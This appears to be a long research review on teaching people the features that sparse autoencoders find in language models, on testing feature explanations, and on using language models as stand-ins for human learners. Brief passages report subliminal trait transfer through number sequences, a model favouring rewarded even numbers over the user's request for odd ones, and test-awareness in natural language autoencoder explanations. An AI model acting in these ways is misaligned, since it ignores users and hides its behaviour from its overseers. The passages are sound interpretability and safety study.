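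Ordinary English also did well when other researchers compared it with new words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to young children, using Mistral 7B. The new word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, and a plain instruction cut it to 55. For the child-friendly answers, the plain instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word only 69%. Both concepts were easy to describe, however, and the researchers had used the same instructions to generate the training examples. A fairer test of new words would use a concept that nobody knows how to describe.

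### Teaching people invented words

People can learn new words from very few examples. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues taught people eight words of an alien language using pictures of just four aliens. For each word, participants saw which of the four it applied to and wrote down what they thought it meant. "Larz", for example, meant having a dashed right antenna, and applied to only one of the aliens.

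Four pictures are enough for eight words if the researchers choose them carefully. A word either applies or doesn't apply to each alien, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. A learner can't tell a pattern from its opposite, because both divide the aliens into the same two groups. For example, a word that applies only to the third alien could mean "dashed antenna", and a word that applies only to the other three could mean "solid antenna". That leaves eight patterns, one for each word.

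The 48 people who took this lesson worked out the correct meaning 65% of the time. They then judged which of the eight words applied to new aliens, and got all eight right 40% of the time. People who had no lesson but could see the same four aliens with their full descriptions got all eight right 20% of the time, and guessing would do so less than 1% of the time. The task did not test memory, because participants could see their notes and the examples on the screen throughout.

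One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so comparing them couldn't reveal its meaning. Still, 23 of the 48 people got it right. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these people reasoned from the other words, most of which described whether some part of the body was dashed or solid. People learning several related features might also use what they know about one to guess another.

Invented words remove one kind of prior knowledge, because nobody starts out knowing what "larz" means. A feature study could do the same by replacing the feature's usual label with a made-up word and choosing examples so that no two plausible meanings fit the same texts. However, everyone in the alien study already knew what a dashed line was, so they learned which familiar property each word referred to rather than a new concept.

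### Traits passed on through meaningless data

People may be unable to learn some of what models learn from text, whether through explanation or practice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named one such case subliminal learning. As Park and colleagues describe it, a model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Inspecting the numbers reveals no sign of owls. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues mention that this happens between models of the same family.

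That restriction suggests that the effect depends on details the two models share rather than on a pattern any careful reader could find. If so, no description of the numbers would help a person recognise them. But failing to notice a pattern doesn't prove that people can't learn it, as Biederman's twenty years with the chick pictures show. In a better test, people would see pairs of sequences, guess which came from the model with the instruction and which from an ordinary copy, and get the answer after each guess, as in the experiment on AI-written text. If they were still right only 50% of the time after hundreds of pairs, that would be reasonable evidence that they couldn't learn the difference.

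Subliminal learning also may not involve a feature that people could be tested on. The second model developed its preference for owls by training on number sequences, and perhaps no single sequence activates a feature related to owls. In that case, a detection task would have no correct answers to teach.

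## When people fail to learn, is the feature or its explanation at fault?

The correct answers in a detection task may be impossible to learn. They come from the SAE, so if a feature activates erratically, even a careful learner will get some wrong.

Suppose a feature activates only on texts about watermelons, but on just 70% of them, and nothing in a text shows whether it will. A test has 50 texts about watermelons and 50 about other things. The feature is active in 35 of the watermelon texts. A learner who says "yes" to all 50 gets 85 of the 100 answers right, and more teaching can't raise that score. If q is the share of test texts about watermelons and s is the share of those that activate the feature, this learner's accuracy is:

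accuracy = 1 − q · (1 − s)

The table compares this learner with someone who has learned nothing and always says "no".

| Watermelon texts that activate the feature | Recognises every watermelon text | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude from the last row that learning to recognise watermelons had made people much worse at the task.

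### How reliably features activate

A feature's sensitivity is the share of suitable texts that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated this for thousands of features. For each one, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini an explanation of the feature, because a bad one would have produced unsuitable texts and made the feature look unreliable. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

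In an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features tested scored at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of interpretability. Most of these had a sensitivity above 0.5, but 82 scored 0.5 or less, including 23 that scored 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance, because a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 will score 0.5 or less on ten texts about 3% of the time. But it would score 0.2 or less only about once in 13,000 tries, so chance can't explain the 23 lowest scores.

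GPT-4.1-mini might also have written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with examples that activated a feature. People rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The raters included at least one of the researchers, but they didn't know where each text came from or which texts had failed.

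This result also matters for teaching, because people looking at a few examples can't see why the feature activates on one text and not on another. Practice might reveal a difference, as it does for chick sexers. Some failures follow a pattern. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one activates instead, so a feature for mathematics might not activate on algebra. The Arabic-script feature's failures on "al-", where a different feature activated, look similar. People could learn an exception like this once someone had found it, so low sensitivity limits their score only if the failures have no pattern they can recognise.

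Larger SAE dictionaries had less reliable features, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92 to 0.94 at about 65,000 entries to 0.85 to 0.87 at about a million. These averages cover only features that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after the examples were shortened. The two requirements excluded 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. A feature picked at random from the largest dictionaries is therefore likely to be rare, or to depend on words that a short test excerpt would leave out.

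### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

A reliable feature can still have a bad explanation. In 2024 the research organisation EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears 1,000 times in a collection of texts, 60 of them after "don't", 40 after "won't" and 900 elsewhere. The table shows the recall (share of activating cases found) and precision (share of "yes" answers that are correct) that a reader would achieve by following each of three possible explanations exactly.

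| Explanation | "Yes" answers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The kinds of text that learners get wrong can help identify the problem. If they wrongly answer "yes" on one kind of text, such as road signs with the word "stop", the explanation is probably too broad. If they miss every case of "won't stop", it is probably too narrow. Mistakes spread across all kinds of text are more likely to come from a learner's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

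EleutherAI found that when a language model was given only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, its explanations were too narrow to cover weaker activations. Explanations based on the whole activation range scored better, partly because the test passages also came from the whole range. The strongest examples can also lead to explanations that are too broad, because they don't include similar text that leaves the feature inactive. For example, ten passages with "don't stop" and "won't stop" don't show whether "please stop" would activate the feature.

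In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by explaining features without examples. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trained the model to describe it. Their best version agreed with the existing explanation for 56% of a broad sample of features with especially clear explanations. But the explanations used for training and testing came from strongly activating examples, so the model may have learned their faults. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these explanations doesn't establish that a new one is correct.

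For some features, no description of the activating text will help. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on an apparently unrelated mix of punctuation and common words like prepositions, but makes the model more likely to produce "she" and "her". A learner who can't see what the passages have in common hasn't missed anything. The useful explanation is how the feature affects the model's output, so a detection task is the wrong test.

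### How the test decides what counts as active

Researchers also have to decide how strongly a feature must activate to count as active, because this threshold affects a learner's score even when their answers stay the same. For example, a learner who says "yes" to the Arabic feature only when they see Arabic script will miss 19% of the tokens that activate it if any activation counts. If only activations above 5 count, the learner will miss just 2%, but saying "yes" to weakly activating Arabic text will now count as a false alarm. One solution is to leave weak activations out of the main test and report results for them separately.

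The choice of texts that don't activate the feature can matter even more. Suppose the watermelon feature has a sensitivity of 70%, and a test uses 50 texts that activate it and 50 that don't. If the researchers choose the inactive texts at random, almost none will be about watermelons, and a good learner can score close to 100%. If all the inactive texts are about watermelons, the same learner will say "yes" to everything and score 50%. A test with only random inactive texts will therefore hide the feature's erratic behaviour, while a test with many inactive texts about watermelons may lead researchers to blame the learner for it.

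To find fairer near misses, researchers could use texts that activate a different feature with a similar direction, an approach EleutherAI has tried for testing explanations. The SAE at least distinguishes these texts from those that activate the original feature, so there is more likely to be a difference that people can learn. Rescaling a learner's score to the highest attainable score works only if researchers estimate that maximum with the same mix of texts as in the learner's test.

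### Is it the model's feature?

People may learn a feature well even though it is partly a product of how researchers trained the SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same language models. They then looked for each latent's counterpart in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A strict match required the two latents to agree closely on both the direction d that a latent adds to the copy and the direction the SAE uses to calculate the latent's activation.

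For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. For a simpler design, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%. The smaller training runs copied the model's activations almost as well as the reference run did, so copying activations well doesn't guarantee that another SAE would find the same features.

Looser matches could be misleading. In one moderately similar pair of features, the explanation from one dictionary was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the other was about mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, the two explanations were nearly the same, and both described comparative words followed by "than" or "as".

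Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the random numbers that training starts from. In two of their three example pairs, the two features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a starting point. Runs that start differently might match less well. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. They also cite research suggesting that the unstable features matter little to the SAE's copy of the activations and that, as a group, they cover a similar part of the activations each time. The SAEs may therefore be dividing the same information in different ways.

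A person who has learned an unstable feature has learned one of several possible divisions. This is fine if they only need to read the output of the SAE it came from, but it is weak evidence that they have learned one of the model's own concepts. Researchers who want to claim that people have learned the model's concepts should teach features that reappear in several separately trained SAEs.

Even a stable feature may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia language models and on copies whose learned weights had been replaced with random numbers. A language model explained a sample of latents from each SAE, then used the explanations to judge highlighted words in a fuzzing test. In many cases, particularly with larger Pythia models,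 it scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models.

Random networks can produce interpretable features because they still respond to their input. If the word "river" always produces a similar pattern of activations, an SAE can find that pattern even in a network with random weights. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, scores fell close to chance. Features from the random networks also tended to activate on only one or a few tokens, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety.

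Someone could therefore learn to recognise a "river" feature perfectly without learning anything that the model gained from training. The trained model may still use such a feature. An ablation test could show this, but a high interpretability score can't. Before teaching a feature as something the model learned in training, researchers should check whether a copy of the model with random weights has a similar one.

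### When reconstruction is the only check

Natural language autoencoders don't use an SAE's dictionary. One model, the verbaliser, puts activations into words, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds them. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, the reconstruction score is:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

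A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this score tests the wrong thing. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from those words alone, so the second claim could be false without lowering the score. If someone replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would depend on how far the new wording moved the reconstruction, not on whether the claim was true.

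Experiments support this argument. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a test used each explanation to pick out its activation from 40 candidates, where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. The test succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% after one claim in the explanation was replaced with a false one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports that a reconstruction can depend on a phrase whose content is false.

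*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A verbaliser normally learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, and is then rewarded for good reconstructions. The researchers trained one autoencoder this way and another that started with deliberately false statements instead of the summaries. The two reached similar reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, even though a judge rated 99.3% of the second one's claims false. The judge also rated more than 92% of the first one's claims false.

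The explanations probably contain more information than these percentages suggest. Even the false ones usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text had a reconstruction score of 0.67. The explanations of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate. About 64% of their claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 24% of their claims about details. Yet the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's reconstruction score was only 0.61, so a higher score doesn't mean more truthful explanations.

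Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model wrote. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at that point suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

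A second experiment is more convincing, because that edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The model had been told that even numbers would be rewarded, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation made the model more likely to give an odd number. The explanations also helped the researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and Russian appeared in the explanations long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

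Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the explanations were confirmed by changing the model's activations and watching its behaviour, or by inspecting its training data, not by the reconstruction score. They are right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and trusting recurring themes more than single claims.

The disagreement matters most when no independent check can settle a claim, such as whether a model privately believes that researchers are testing it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, explanations tended to mention testing less often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the model were only detecting that a prompt looked artificial, without believing anything about a test. The experiment makes it more plausible that the model believes it is being tested, but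 doesn't rule out this alternative.

False claims are at least partly fixable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced them by changing the method in several ways, including using activations from several layers and positions. However, they found that long training could make the explanations worse for some auditing tasks.

A lesson based on such explanations should include only claims that have passed a separate check, because a learner may otherwise fail by believing a false one. Chen tested explanations by asking a separate model to make predictions from either the right explanation or one for a different activation. The same comparison with people would show whether an explanation gave them information specific to its activation, but not whether every claim in it was true.

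### Finding the fault

When people fail to learn a feature, researchers should first check whether the feature is consistent, then whether the explanation is accurate, and only then how well they taught it. An inconsistent feature limits how well any explanation can work, and an inaccurate explanation can make good teaching look ineffective.

To check whether a feature is consistent, researchers can write new texts that resemble its examples and see how many activate it. If the true rate is 80%, fifty texts would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 25 for ten texts. If the feature often fails to activate, they should look for an exception that people could learn before giving up on it. They should also check for the feature in other SAEs and in a random copy of the model, since a person can learn a feature perfectly even if it reveals little about the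 model.

Someone who didn't write the explanation can test it by applying it to new texts, with the wording in front of them and plenty of time. Their precision and recall show how accurately a careful reader can recognise the feature from the explanation without having to remember it. If this reader does well and the learners don't, the teaching is probably at fault. The table gives three invented cases in which learners get the same score for different reasons.

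| Feature | Highest attainable score | Careful reader with the explanation | Learners after teaching | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 72% | 70% | Feature |
| B | 95% | 72% | 70% | Explanation |
| C | 95% | 92% | 70% | Teaching |

More practice is unlikely to help with feature A, but it might help with feature C, and so might a shorter, more memorable explanation. For feature B, researchers should rewrite the explanation using examples from the whole activation range and some near misses. Learners who also get examples with feedback may score higher than the careful reader, which would mean they had noticed something the explanation leaves out. Researchers could then start the rewrite with the texts that these learners get right and the reader gets wrong.

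## Can a language model stand in for the human learner?

Checking a feature, its explanation and the teaching takes people hours, and there are far too many features to do this for each one. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that the published SAEs for just two small open models would need tens of millions of explanations. Measuring learning takes even longer. Researchers would need 100 people in each of two groups to detect a six-point effect of the explanation on one feature. With a 20-minute lesson, that would take about 67 hours of participants' time and cost $800 at $12 an hour. Doing this for a million features would cost $800 million.

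Language models are much cheaper than human learners. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o mini could test the explanations of a million features for $125, using five excerpts for each feature. Researchers therefore usually have one model write an explanation and another judge it.

### One model explains, another predicts

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) labelled every neuron of GPT-2, using a method that later work followed. GPT-4 read excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then received the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

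According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked whether neurons activated on all the text that fitted their explanations and on nothing else. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and there was little sign that the neurons played the causal role in the model that their explanations implied.

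An explanation can get a high simulation score and still be wrong because researchers usually test it on a mix of the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and a few random ones. For example, a feature might activate on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", while the explanation is just "stop", which is too broad. In five top excerpts and five random ones, "stop" will probably appear only after "don't" or "won't", so the broad explanation would get a correlation of 1. If the test covered all 1,000 appearances of "stop", of which only 100 activate the feature, the correlation would be about 0.32.

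Paulo and colleagues therefore gave language models the detection and fuzzing tasks instead. In their main comparisons, each latent had 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The scores therefore reflect weak activations as well as strong ones, and explanations that are too broad score lower. However, the inactive excerpts were chosen at random, so few of them are near misses.

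The methods differ in which explanations they score highly. Across 600 latents, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that need less compute. Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation makes the activating text easier for a model to predict, and embedding scoring measures how similar the explanation and the text are. Their correlations with simulation scores were only 0.20 and 0.33, respectively. Another method, intervention scoring, strengthens a feature and tests whether the explanation fits what the model then writes. For example, it can give a high score to a good explanation of a feature that makes the model write about reputation, even if the text that activates the feature has no simple pattern.

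Newer systems have mostly added to these methods rather than replaced them. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes an explanation, tests it against the SAE's real activations and revises it, but its seven measures still include detection and fuzzing.

A detection score depends on the reader as well as the explanation. EleutherAI found that smaller models scored lower with the same explanations. It also cautioned that explanations people find good might need different scoring methods. The scoring model has the explanation in its prompt, so at best it stands in for a careful reader who can look at the explanation while applying it. The score doesn't measure what a learner would remember once the explanation was gone.

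### Putting a model through the lesson

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to a lesson. Language models predicted the answers of text classifiers, just as people had predicted those of image classifiers in the study by Colin and colleagues. One classifier sorted short biographies by profession. The simulator, the model in the learner's place, first read a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that mattered for each profession. For example, it might read that "surgeon" depended on a concept whose strongest words included "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel". In some versions it then saw examples with the classifier's answers. Finally, it predicted the classifier's answers for new biographies, which came without explanations.

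Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts, in 24,560 combinations of classifier, data, prompt and other settings, for about $7. They scored each method by the share of the classifier's answers that the simulator predicted correctly. With GPT-4o mini as the simulator, concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons, and SAE concepts did so in 57%, counting a tie as half a win. The two worst methods won fewer than half, so their explanations were slightly worse than none.

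The simulator's prior knowledge complicates these results. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o mini could already tell a surgeon from a nurse and did not use the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". But a simulator told that Class_0 goes with scalpels can infer that the label means surgeons, then rely on its prior knowledge of surgeons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clarifying the task. Poché and colleagues themselves say that the simulators did not understand the model they had to predict.

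The paper didn't check its rankings against people. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the methods much as GPT-4o mini did, which shows that language models agree with one another, but the paper acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking. This matters for teaching because the simulators did better with bare lists of words than with labels from a stronger model, whereas people might well find a label easier to use and remember.

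As evidence that models resemble people, Poché and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat a human experiment with seven language models. In the original experiment, an app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants rated the app's explanations in 16 cases, predicted its answers in 16 new ones, and said how confident they were. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) found that the two best models reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical results. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, reproduced all the results about prediction, and most of the results it failed to reproduce were about confidence.

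*ConSim* describes this as a high correlation with human performance, which is generous. If each match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more out of nine about a quarter of the time. These were also the best of seven models, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The perfect match on prediction is more encouraging, since prediction is the part closest to learning. However, the match was in which conditions gave higher accuracy. Qwen's accuracy itself was less close to people's, especially with the unfamiliar chemicals. The human results were also published in 2023, so Bombassei De Bona and colleagues could not rule out that they were in the models' training data.

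These models are all old now. Newer ones would probably predict a classifier's answers better, but they wouldn't necessarily be more like people. In the same work, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 matched the human results less well than the 8-billion version.

### Replacing the judges of images

The best-validated substitute for human participants was made for image models and doesn't use a language model. The two-way matching experiment on 767 units had cost at least $12,000, and repeating it for every unit in 835 models would have cost more than a billion dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar two images are, which its developers had tuned to match human judgements.

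The program makes the same choice between two new images as the participants did. For each new image q, it calculates:

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the barely activating images

If q⁺ is the new image that does activate the unit and q⁻ is the one that doesn't, the probability of choosing correctly is:

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose the unit responds to stripes. A zebra might have an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating images and 0.3 to the others, a difference of 0.3. A lake might have 0.2 and 0.3, a difference of −0.1. Subtracting the lake's difference from the zebra's gives 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which favours the zebra. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

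For single units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. Each human figure came from about 30 responses, so even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. For the average scores of whole models, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used their score to pick untested units from two models that it predicted would be easiest or hardest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People found the units easy or hard as predicted, with a correlation of 0.85. This test is much stronger evidence than a match with existing data, because the predictions were made before the participants responded.

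The program compares whole images without any information about what a unit responds to. If it predicts people's accuracy almost as well as their own responses allow, people may also be doing much of the task by overall resemblance, like a participant who matches one fish to other fish without noticing the scales. The score may still miss differences that people notice. An early comparison using the score found no systematic advantage for SAE features over a model's original units, whereas Colin and colleagues found that people did four to nine points better with dictionary directions. The two projects used different dictionaries, so this is only weak evidence.

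The score cannot measure learning, because the program's judgements of similarity are fixed. The program would do no better on a unit's hundredth trial than on its first. The human experiments that validate the score also prevented people from learning individual units.

### When "learnability" describes a machine

Some papers use "learnability" to mean something else. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied methods that explain an image model's answer by listing familiar concepts, such as a bed and a lamp for "bedroom". They measured a concept's learnability by how well a simple classifier could detect it from the activations of a standard image network. Their measure, normalised average precision, is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept ahead of images without it, and it corrects for how common the concept is.

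The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection, compared with 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. For example, the bathroom scene scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9% and 18.8%. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasonably doubt that a model recognises a bathroom by first finding a shower if showers are harder for it to detect.

The classifier's performance doesn't show whether a person can learn the concept. The classifier does badly on showers, but almost any adult can already recognise one, so there is nothing to teach. A classifier trained on an SAE's activations could also detect a feature perfectly even if people couldn't learn it at all, because the feature's activation is one of its inputs.

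In the same paper, 125 people had to say which concepts from a list were present in an image. They found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had eight, 61.0% when it had 16, and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per image rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds, but the time per concept fell from about 2.2 to 1.4 seconds, so people may have hurried or lost patience. The longer lists also didn't help them predict the model's answer. Nobody was learning new concepts, but the result suggests a limit on how many features an auditor could watch for at once, which testing one feature at a time would not reveal.

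### Where a model and a person would learn differently

A language model has usually learned far more concepts than any one person. In the invented example of litotes, the name alone hardly helped people. A capable model has already learned what litotes is, so it would probably do almost as well with the name as with the explanation. Researchers who relied on the model would conclude that the explanation added little, even though it produced nearly all of the gain for people. Hiding the name, as Poché and colleagues did, doesn't remove what the model has learned about the concept.

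Forgetting is just as hard to imitate. A lesson stays in a model's prompt word for word, so early examples remain as available as later ones, and a model doesn't get bored. If researchers delete the lesson, the model loses all of it, whereas a person might keep half of their gain after a week. Researchers could instead train the model's weights on the lesson, as Schut and colleagues did with their AlphaZero students, but there is no reason to expect the model to forget as a person does. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues found that models generally matched people better when the models kept a record of their earlier answers, though the results also became more variable. They studied this within a single session rather than over days.

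Models may also share associations that people don't have. Gemma and Gemini, both Google models, treated the word "lack" as an instruction to give short answers. An explanation could get a high detection score through wording that means little to a person. The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and judges the explanations, as in *Group-SAE* (2024), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both. A judging model from a different company might share fewer associations with the model that wrote the explanation.

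None of this contradicts the close agreement between Claude and the two human judges on the intruder task. Agreement about which features are easy to recognise doesn't imply agreement about which ones people can learn. These invented scores show how the two can come apart:

| Feature | People before | People after | People's gain | Model before | Model after | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
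| A | 55% | 60% | 5 | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| B | 65% | 75% | 10 | 70% | 96% | 26 |
| C | 75% | 90% | 15 | 80% | 97% | 17 |
| D | 85% | 95% | 10 | 90% | 98% | 8 |

The four features rank in the same order for people and the model, both before and after the lesson. But the model gains most on feature A, where people gain least, and the correlation between the two sets of gains is −0.63. A researcher who used the model's gains to choose which features to teach people would therefore start with feature A. Spangher and colleagues' estimates of which concepts models can put into words have the same limitation, because they depend on the models that receive the message.

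### What a validation would require

To show that a model can replace human learners, researchers would have to give people and the model the same lessons on the same features. In both cases, one group would get the true explanation and another an irrelevant one, and all groups would get the same examples and feedback. The researchers would then compare how much the true explanation helped people with how much it helped the model. The lesson would have to be hidden from people during their test, and the researchers would have to decide in advance what the model could keep from the lesson during its own test.

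The study would need many features, because each one contributes a single point to the correlation. With ten features, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.95. With 30 features, the range would be about 0.6 to 0.9.

It would also need enough people per feature. Suppose the true explanation effects have a standard deviation of six points across features, and scores vary as much as Baer and colleagues assumed. With 25 people per group for each feature, noise in the human results would limit even a perfect substitute to a correlation of about 0.81 with them. With 100 people per group, the limit would be about 0.94. A study of 30 features with 25 people per group needs 1,500 lessons, or 300 people taking five lessons each. Some experiments on image models have already been larger.

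It also matters which people the model is compared with. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared language models with 38 human judges of explanations, including 22 with master's degrees and ten with doctorates. A model that matches such a group may be a poor guide to how crowd workers would learn, especially if the workers know fewer of the concepts beforehand.

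If the model's results match people's on the first set of features, researchers should run a second test like the one for the Machine Interpretability Score. They would use the model to pick new features for which it predicts large or small explanation effects, then give the lessons to new people. They should report familiar and unfamiliar concepts separately, since a model could do well overall by predicting only how quickly people match a familiar concept to a label. They should also compare mistakes on individual texts. If people given an explanation of flattery wrongly say "yes" to sincere praise while the model misses plainly worded flattery, they have learned different things, even if their average scores are similar.
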